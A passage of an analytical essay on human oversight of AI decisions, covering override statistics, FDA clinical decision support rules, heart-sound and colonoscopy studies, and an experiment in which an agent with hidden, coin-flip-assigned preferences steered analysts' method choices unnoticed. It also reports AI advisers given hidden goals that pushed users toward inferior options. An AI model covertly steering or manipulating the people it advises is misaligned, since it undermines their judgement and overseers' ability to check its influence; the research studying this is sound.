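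Someone also has to establish the track record. Anyone can check a weather forecast the next day, but a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan. In some fields, the right answer is in dispute. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system whose provider measures fairness statistically, while EU non-discrimination law relies more on context and judicial intuition. An output could be right by one standard and wrong by the other. Until someone chooses a standard, neither the AI's track record nor the overseer's catch rate has a definite value.

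### Evidence from the AI, and answers that are easy to check

The third premise requires evidence that does not come from the AI, but an AI can sometimes provide useful evidence about its own errors. The experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used several AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence tracked whether they were right. When confidence tracked correctness better, participants more often ended up more accurate than both the AI and their own initial answers. The AI's confidence helped them tell good advice from bad.

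A weaker version of the premise still holds. We can know that an AI's confidence scores are reliable only if someone has checked them against answers from another source. The scores also help least when the AI is confidently wrong, which is when an overseer is most needed.

Checking poses a different problem for the argument, because it gives overseers independent evidence even if they couldn't find the answer themselves. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the example of an AI that reports whether a maze has a route to the exit. If the AI highlights a route, a person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The AI supplied the route but not the walls, so this check satisfies the third premise and gives the person an independent justification for accepting the answer. The person doesn't have to be able to solve the maze, so the argument can't show that overseers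 always need to be able to reproduce a decision.

Even in a maze, the check works better when the AI reports that there is a route than when it reports that there is none, because in the second case it has nothing to highlight. And if a highlighted route runs through a wall, another route may still exist.

Few of the tasks that researchers have studied let people check an answer the way they can check a path against the walls of a maze. When an AI predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, people have nothing comparable to check the prediction against. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results on AI advice with explanations, and judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They also did so in three of the other 24, but in those three they did just as well without the explanations. Methods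 such as debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, are meant to make more answers checkable.

### When the AI is better than the overseer

Overseers can also make decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In almost all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The effects are reported as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations; 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54), but outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46).

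Two of the tasks used the same set-up and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since covered generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people again did better on average with AI than alone (g = 0.53). The combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included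 the AI's performance alone. Results varied greatly between studies, so the averages are weak evidence about any particular hospital or office.

Campagner and colleagues prove a result that helps explain the losses. They assume that the AI is more accurate than the human and that the human never changes an answer the two agree on. The combination then beats the AI alone if and only if the human's overrides are right more often than wrong.

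If the same 1,000 cases are yes-or-no decisions, each override reverses the AI's answer. The overseer with the 80% catch rate corrects 40 errors and introduces 19, which leaves 29 wrong decisions instead of 50. The overseer with the 10% catch rate corrects five and introduces 19, which leaves 64. With a 2% false override rate, an overseer has to catch at least 38% of the errors to avoid introducing more than they correct. Approvals can be informative at a much lower catch rate, even when the overrides do net harm. If a better AI made only 10 errors, the same false override rate would introduce about 20, so even an overseer who caught all 10 would leave more wrong decisions than the AI made alone.

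Campagner and colleagues looked at seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, the doctors' overrides were wrong more often than right. In one of these, radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer 440 times when the AI disagreed, and were wrong in 238 of those cases. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. In a study of bowel lesions, the endoscopists were initially more accurate than the AI (77% against 73%). They were right in 954 of their overrides and wrong in 251, and their final accuracy was 80%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes another radiology study, in which access to AI predictions didn't improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight.

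This evidence counts against letting a weaker person overrule a stronger AI, but it fits the second premise well. Most of the people who made results worse could not tell when the AI was wrong, and those who could do the task well on their own generally improved results. The comparison isn't controlled, since tasks on which people beat AI may differ from other tasks in many ways. Still, an organisation that can't find anyone who catches a useful share of the AI's errors should probably stop asking for case-by-case approval rather than appoint someone anyway.

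A person who performs worse than the AI can still be useful if they have information the AI lacks. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema but ignores that he has just broken his leg. The nurse with the allergy record is another example. Organisations can limit the damage from bad overrides by sending disputed cases to a second reviewer instead of accepting the overseer's answer. They can also give people and AI separate parts of the task. *AutoAnalysis* found better results in experiments with some division of labour, though this is a correlation and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

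### If the overseer can do the work, why use the AI?

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, concludes that police forces can't have both the full productivity gain from general-purpose AI and meaningful human oversight. With an older tool that produces a risk score, an officer can add context that the tool lacks. But a general-purpose AI that summarises evidence or writes an assessment does the officer's own analytical work. To find an error in it, the officer must either know the correct analysis already, which makes the AI's contribution redundant, or work it out, which repeats the work that the AI was supposed to save. The paper recommends pausing operational use until better methods of evaluation exist.

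An organisation that claims both benefits for every document does face the dilemma, but being able to do the work doesn't require doing it every time. Suppose an analysis takes an hour and reading the AI's version takes five minutes. Doing a hundred analyses by hand would take 100 hours. Reading all of the AI's versions and redoing ten from scratch would take a little over 18 hours. The ten would give a rough idea of how often the AI is wrong, but mistakes in the other 90 could still go unnoticed. An organisation that can't accept that risk would have to redo every analysis, so it would save no time.

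An AI can still help an overseer who is able to decide without it. The people who classified birds were better at the task than the AI, but its advice still raised their accuracy by nine percentage points. It may not have saved them any time.

### Responsibility, appeals and breakdowns

Some reasons for wanting a capable overseer would remain even if the AI were more accurate than any human.

It is unfair to blame a reviewer for an error they had no way of recognising. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. How responsible people feel doesn't settle how responsible they are, but the result fits the usual view that responsibility requires both knowledge and causal influence. An organisation that wants to hold a reviewer responsible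 for each decision therefore needs one who can judge each case. It can instead hold someone responsible for choosing the system and where to use it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people must keep authority over what a system is supposed to do, remain accountable for it and be able to halt it, but that none of this requires them to approve individual actions.

Accountability to the person affected is more demanding. If a benefits office turns down an applicant, someone has to be able to give reasons based on the applicant's own file. Saying that the system is right 95% of the time doesn't explain why this applicant doesn't qualify. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends checking that a different judge actually re-examines the case on appeal. It also warns against measuring an appeals process by the number of cases it receives, because people may not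 know the procedure or may be afraid to use it.

Finally, an organisation may have to carry on when the AI fails. With no output to check or justify, staff must be able to reach decisions themselves, and there must be enough staff to do so. Suppose ten officers used to decide 20 files a day each, and two officers now review all 200 with an AI's help. Both might easily pass the test, but in an outage they could decide only 40 files a day. Their skills may also have faded, like those of Bainbridge's plant operators. An organisation that can wait for repairs has less reason to worry about either problem.

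### Which version of the test each argument supports

The four-step argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one it started with. Someone who approves individual cases must be able to find reasons in the case for rejecting a wrong output, often enough that their overrides do more good than harm. This is a form of independent justification. Reproduction is one way to achieve it, and may be the only way when an answer can't be checked and the overseer has no information that the AI lacks. The other arguments support different versions:

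| Argument | Version of the test it supports |
|---|---|
| Some answers are easy to check | Independent justification, which checking can provide |
| A track record can justify reliance | Reproduction of a sample by someone, unless events reveal the right answers |
| Institutions can monitor many cases | The same, with no requirement for each reviewer |
| A weaker human can harm a better AI's results | Reproduction, with a comparison of right and wrong overrides |
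| An able overseer makes the AI pointless | Ability to reproduce any case, with actual reproduction only in a sample |
| Reviewers should be responsible for their decisions | Independent justification in each case, if the reviewer is the one held responsible |
| The person affected deserves reasons | Independent justification, by a different person on appeal |
| Work must continue if the AI fails | Reproduction, at the speed and volume that the work requires |

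## Clinical decision support: doctors who can decide alone and still follow the machine

Clinical decision support is software that helps health professionals choose tests, diagnoses or treatments. In the United States it can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016, on a condition that closely resembles independent reconstructability. The guidance document FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, and software has to meet all of them to escape regulation as a device:

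1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

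The first criterion excludes much of medical AI. A program that reads X-rays, for example, is still a device no matter how well a radiologist can review its answers. The fourth criterion matters most for software that works from the patient's record.

### What the doctor must be able to review

One of the FDA's examples of software that meets the fourth criterion lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. It shows the doctor which patients and users it is for, which items it took from the record, and whether any expected item was missing. It also describes in plain language how the developers built and tested it, names the practice guidelines it applies, and shows how this patient's details match the criteria in those guidelines. A doctor can check the patient's test results against the guideline to see whether the treatment fits. A doctor who does this has an independent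 justification, even if they would not have thought of the treatment themselves.

The FDA asks for similar information whatever method the software uses, including machine learning. The developer should describe the data so that doctors can judge whether it represents their own patients, and report validation results so that they can see where the software performs poorly. This mostly helps a doctor judge how far to trust the software in general. A doctor who knows that a model did well in a trial of 5,000 patients still has no reason based on this patient's case to follow its advice. The FDA also asks for patient-specific information, which does more to provide such a reason.

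In two further examples, whether a program is a device depends on the documents it gives the doctor. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies, and the other ranks treatments for depression in the same way. The chemotherapy program meets the fourth criterion because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. In both examples, the FDA assumes that the doctor has enough time and training to assess the studies.

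### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The statute has not changed, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, but the FDA changed its interpretation in two ways that are relevant to oversight.

The FDA now deals with urgent decisions under the fourth criterion instead of the third. It reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed, and that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. An article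 in the National Law Review noted a leftover reference to urgency under the third criterion, and the FDA deleted such wording in a corrected version on 29 January.

The new location makes better sense because whether a doctor can review advice depends on the time available, and documentation won't help someone who has thirty seconds. The FDA allows software for urgent decisions but regulates the product instead of relying on the doctor's review, which is reasonable when that review probably won't happen.

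The other change is that the new version permits software to offer a single recommendation more explicitly than the 2022 one did, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The FDA still says that software giving one specific output fails the third criterion. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. A program that predicts a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke also qualifies, unless it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

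This makes rubber-stamping somewhat easier, because a doctor given one suggestion only has to agree with it instead of choosing from, say, an unranked list of five antibiotics. But adding four bad options just to force a choice would be pointless, and a ranked list also singles out one option. The software must still meet the fourth criterion, so the doctor at least has the information needed to review the suggestion.

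The rule depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, not on whether the doctor uses them. The same program therefore has the same legal status whether or not the doctor using it could choose the antibiotic unaided. The closest the FDA comes to testing clinicians is to say that some developers may need to run usability tests. This is understandable, since the agency regulates products and can't examine every doctor who uses one. But a hospital shouldn't treat the exemption as evidence that its doctors review the software's recommendations.

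### An AI that got worse while doctors were listening

The fourth criterion rests on an assumption that a doctor who has the evidence, the time and the training will rely on their own judgement. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, put something very like this to the test. (Their AI analysed heart sounds, so the exemption presumably wouldn't cover it. The FDA treats software that analyses coughs as a device.)

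The study had 48 participants in Germany. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI, and could replay a recording as often as they liked.

The researchers had edited the AI's advice in advance. It was right for nine of the ten recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. Participants did not know about this decline, and the researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

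Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Requiring an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing. It also directly tests reproduction, because it records what each person decided without the AI.

Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Participants who had seen the AI's advice first caught 65% of its errors, and those who had answered alone first caught only 52%.

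Among the people who answered first, unaided accuracy at hearing murmurs showed no significant change over the four blocks, and in each of the last three it was higher than participants' accuracy with the AI. In the last block there were two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one, so its answer contradicted every correct first answer and matched every mistaken one. A drop in accuracy from first to final answers therefore means that people gave up more correct answers than they gained. They had recorded those correct answers without the AI just before changing them.

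Being able to reproduce a decision is therefore not enough for oversight. The overseer also has to stand by their own answer when the AI disagrees, and these participants may have been reasonable not to. If a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in about 86% of the disagreements. Anyone who believed the advertised figure had a good reason to switch, and the participants lacked evidence that it no longer applied.

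Schlicker and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation. In the group that answered first, people lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although their answers were as good as before. They seem to have taken the disagreements as a sign that their own judgment was getting worse. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so, ten from the group that saw the AI's advice first and eight from the group that answered first.

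The doctors could have noticed the malfunction by counting how often they disagreed with the AI. A doctor who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 96% of the time would be expected to disagree on about two recordings in ten. Once the AI is wrong every time, they disagree on eight. Few people keep such a tally while listening for murmurs, but software can if it has the doctor's first answer to compare with the AI's. That is a good reason to collect first answers even if doing so doesn't improve the doctor's final one. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

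They propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and AI together do better than the AI alone, or together they do no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard in the first block, scoring 81% to the AI's 90%. In the other three blocks they beat the AI but did worse than a person alone, so they missed the second. A hospital would have done best to follow the AI for ten recordings and then switch it off, but almost none of the participants realized when it was time to stop following it.

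The result is weak evidence that answering first does harm, and better evidence that this kind of cognitive forcing didn't help much. The gap of 12.5 percentage points in the last block is little more than one recording per person, and with 24 people in each group, its margin of error is roughly 14 points either way. The two groups differed significantly in how their accuracy changed over the four blocks, but not in their overall accuracy.

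Several features of the experiment also make it unlike a clinic:

- Participants judged a single sound, without examining the patient or seeing vital signs. A doctor with more information has more reasons to resist bad advice.
- The AI collapsed over 40 recordings, always in the same order. Real faults may be subtler, or come and go, and tiredness may explain some of the decline.
- The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the AI's errors.
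- Nearly half of the participants reported no professional experience, and only one in six had used digital recordings of heart sounds before. Experience made no difference to the results, but a study with 11 experienced doctors could easily miss one.

### Earlier experiments on wrong advice

Radiologists had already shown the same weakness. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on the standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting the category, but the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

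Experience helped here, which fits the idea that people who do a task well alone are better at spotting an AI's errors. But even the most experienced readers, whose ordinary job was to read mammograms without advice, misread more than half of the ones that came with bad advice.

Cognitive forcing looked more promising in 2021. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people online to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or click to ask for it. Together, these three designs made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, though they sometimes still did. People disliked the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

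The heart-sound study doesn't refute this. Its participants were medically trained and had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and the comparison group saw a verdict without an explanation. A plausible reading of both results is that answering first helps people who would otherwise not think about the case, but helps less when someone has thought about it and then concludes that the AI is more likely to be right. If so, hospitals that adopt cognitive forcing also need to give doctors current information about how often the AI is wrong.

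### Double reading

Many European breast screening programmes have long had two radiologists read every mammogram, with a third reader or a meeting to settle disagreements. The second reading tests whether the first decision can be reproduced independently only if the second radiologist doesn't know what the first one decided, and not every programme requires this.

Double reading differs from cognitive forcing in who resolves a disagreement. In the heart-sound study, participants who had answered first decided for themselves whether to keep their answer, and could drop it without explaining why. In double reading, the first opinion stays on record and someone else resolves any disagreement, so readers can't abandon their answer and don't need the courage to stand by it.

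A hospital could treat an AI as one of the two readers. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of scans and a radiologist, working without its output, is right about 80%, with independent errors. Of every 100 scans, the AI gets ten wrong. The radiologist disagrees with it on eight of those, which go to the third reader, and the other two errors go undetected. If the AI got every scan wrong, 80 of every 100 would go to the third reader, and the hospital would quickly notice.

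But the radiologist also disagrees with the AI on 18 scans that the AI got right. The third reader therefore has to judge 26 scans in every 100, and judge them well for any of this to be worthwhile. A third reader who knows which opinion came from the AI may simply side with the AI, which brings back the original problem one step later. The errors also won't be fully independent, since a faint tumour is hard for both the radiologist and the AI to detect. And the hospital still pays for a full human reading of every scan, so it saves only the cost of the second radiologist.

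The saving disappears if the remaining radiologist looks at the AI's marks first. The hospital would still nominally have two readings, but the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that the radiologist would often repeat the AI's reading.

### Colonoscopy after the AI arrives

Double reading and cognitive forcing both rely on doctors keeping the ability to decide alone. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can develop into cancer, and patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to get bowel cancer later. Many clinics now use AI that marks suspected polyps on the live video.

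*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

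If the AI caused the fall, it reduced experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth within a few months. But the study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so differences in patients or season may have contributed. Each period also lasted only three months, which is too short to rule out an unrelated trend.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

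| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for the mix of patients, their detection rate afterwards was not significantly different from their starting rate, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the AI. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so this result is rather uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure in Poland was 0.69. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies measured slightly different things.

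Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using the AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may fade once a doctor gets used to working without the AI again. They also mention an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the screen when an AI was marking polyps. A doctor with that habit might search less thoroughly without the AI but still be fully able to recognise a polyp.

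The Polish arrangement is more relevant to oversight because someone who supervises an AI every day hasn't had months to recover from using it. A hospital should therefore measure unaided performance while the AI is in regular use. A temporary loss of skill still matters if it lasts as long as the doctor has the job. It would be easier to remedy than a permanent one, though, perhaps with regular sessions without the AI, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring doctors to answer first may also help preserve their skills, but lengthen consultations. Preserving skills might justify the practice even where it catches no extra errors.

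### Diagnoses that most doctors would miss

The doctors discussed so far could do the task reasonably well alone. In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for its MAI-DxO system on cases where most doctors can't. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system gave the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials.

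The 304 very hard cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and make up one part of the benchmark. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes their format. The doctor or AI starts with limited information, chooses which questions to ask and which tests to run, and gives a diagnosis when ready. A gatekeeper language model releases facts about the patient only on request. This is a demanding form of reproduction because the physician must work out what to look for as well as what it means.

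The gap extends beyond rare diseases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on the benchmark's more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. On the hard cases, physicians without books or online references scored only 22%, so it matters a great deal which tools an overseer may use. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, and physicians in 55%.

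Suppose one of these physicians works through 100 of the hard cases and then compares answers with the AI, which gets 17 wrong. If their errors are independent, the physician gets about six of those 17 right, but also gets about 53 wrong that the AI got right. A physician who always preferred their own diagnosis would therefore lose about 53 correct answers to fix about six. Always deferring to the AI would avoid that harm, but the physician's approvals would add no information. To be useful, the physician would have to distinguish the six cases from the 53, and they can't do that from their own diagnosis alone. Any errors they share with the AI would make matters worse.

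The benchmark leaves out some of what makes doctors useful. Microsoft tested physicians working alone, not teams of specialists, so a hospital might be able to reconstruct diagnoses that a single generalist cannot. In the simulated cases, the physician and the AI could get the same facts from the same gatekeeper. On a ward, the doctor can see that the patient is limping or seems afraid of a relative, and the AI may never learn of it. The results also don't show whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent evaluations.

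A doctor can sometimes check a diagnosis they would never have found. If the AI suggests a rare infection that a blood test can reliably detect, a positive result independently justifies the diagnosis, and a negative one is a good reason to reject it. But some diagnoses have no such test, and some tests are too dangerous or too slow to use. In those cases, a doctor who can't find the answer alone has little evidence beyond the AI's explanation of why the diagnosis fits.

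## When the overseer's reasons come from the AI

A doctor who accepts a diagnosis because the AI's explanation sounds right can repeat that explanation to the patient. If the explanation is good and based on the patient's own test results, anyone who asks the doctor to justify the decision will hear good reasons and might conclude that the doctor judged the case independently. Legal duties to give reasons can lead people to the same conclusion.

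According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. An experiment published in October 2026 shows how unsafe that assumption can be. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work with an AI agent whose opinions depended on a coin flip.

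### The coin flip experiment

The analysts advised the board of a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service that about 40% of members had joined. The service would be worth expanding if it raised productivity by about 3–4%. The analysts had all passed a test on causal inference, the methods for estimating what effect something has. They spent about an hour on the task with Claude Code.

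The board had not said how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to choose a measure, along with making three other choices of method. Each choice was between two defensible options. The figures in the last column come from a Chinese news account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026).

| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
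| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or count bigger producers more | 90% |
| Comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only farms that joined, or the full membership | 81% |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, which was enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat this option as its own view and make the best honest case for it. It could not lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

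Across the four choices, the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so analysts who ignored the agent would still match it half the time. The agent therefore decided fewer than 86% of the choices. If it decided a share s, and the analysts made the rest by themselves and matched the coin in half of those, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86, so s = 0.72. Herdagdelen and colleagues get the same 72 percentage points by comparing how often analysts picked an option when the agent favoured it and when it favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

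In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. When the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent over 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, but gave way after the agent argued against two parts of it.

The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. According to 新智元, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the service when the agent favoured that, and 36% when it favoured the opposite. The registered estimate of the effect is 17 points (p = 0.069), so chance could explain it. By that stage the analysts had an estimate and the board had a threshold, so there was less left to argue about.

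But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips on method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An organisation that asks its experts to approve only the final recommendation would therefore miss most of the agent's influence on it.

### Why everyone could pass a simple test

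Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without access to the conversation. In these explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

If a board member asked one of the analysts why the report measures yield per hectare, the analyst would give a relevant reason that fits the data. If the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would probably have given an equally relevant reason for measuring yield per dollar. Every participant had a defensible choice and a ready-made argument for it, so all of them could have passed a test that required only good reasons based on the case.

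Deleting everything the AI wrote from the file doesn't solve the problem either, because it would expose only an analyst whose sole reason was that the agent recommended the option. An argument about land and crop yields is equally valid whoever thought of it, and a board member who hears it can't tell whether it came from the analyst or the AI.

Experiments on automation bias usually plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. That is impossible when neither option is wrong. Counting agreement wouldn't work either, since an expert and an AI may agree because they both know the subject. The coin flip that decided which option the agent favoured had no connection to the data or to anyone's training, so if analysts chose an option much more often when the agent favoured it, the agent must have been the cause. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026)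 points out that a reviewer looking for mistakes would have found nothing wrong with these choices.

It isn't necessarily a problem if a good reason comes from an AI, since people get reasons from colleagues and textbooks all the time. An analyst who weighs the agent's argument against the alternative and agrees with it has used their own judgement. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or just went along.

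Many analysts seem to have weighed the options little. KIberblick reports that the agent gave its view first in 77% of the decisions and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even a sincerely persuaded analyst is a poor check on the agent if they would have been just as persuaded of the opposite. The report may be good, but the board shouldn't count the analyst's approval as a second opinion on the method.

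It is harder to say how much the analysts noticed. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but the survey asked why they had chosen an option, a question they could answer honestly without mentioning who suggested it. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, which isn't clearly a mistake, since they had done an hour's work on it. Their confidence ratings are more informative: analysts who took the agent's side on all four choices averaged 71 out of 100, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

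People can also miss an AI's influence when it is making their choices worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Advisers with a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 87% of the people who used one version of the misaligned adviser still called it helpful, as did 79% of those who used a version with added persuasion tactics. The figure for a neutral adviser was 97.5%.

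### How far the result carries over to ordinary work

The hidden instructions made the agent argue for one side, and an ordinary agent may push less hard. Even when the researchers assigned it no preferences, though, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. This shows that it has consistent default preferences, but not how strongly it would defend them against a user who disagreed.

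The study was small, with fifty people working on one synthetic dataset. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People who know their field well may have firmer views about what to measure. However, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

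The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. The late registration casts little doubt on the 72-point effect, because that effect is far too large for a convenient choice of analysis to explain, and the coin flips were random regardless of when the plan was registered. It gives more reason for caution about the final recommendation, where the evidence was already borderline.

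The agent also seems to have reduced serious flaws in the work. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI, and reviewers who didn't know which reports were which found serious flaws in the methods or code of six of their reports. They found such flaws in only three of the 50 reports written with the agent. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. The gap in flaws is unlikely to be due to chance, but because the 11 chose to work without AI, they may differ from the analysts who used the agent.

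If the benefit is real, banning the agent would be a bad way to protect the analysts' independence. Their conclusions to the board would be more their own, but more of those conclusions would be invalid.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) seems to point the other way on both errors and expertise. In it, 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to break up the task and scrutinise the output. The results are compatible because this study compared heavier and lighter users of an agent, not users and non-users. Expertise may also help more with finding an invalid solution than with noticing that someone has argued for only one of two valid ones, though with 20 participants this is only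 a plausible guess.

### Explaining one's own choices

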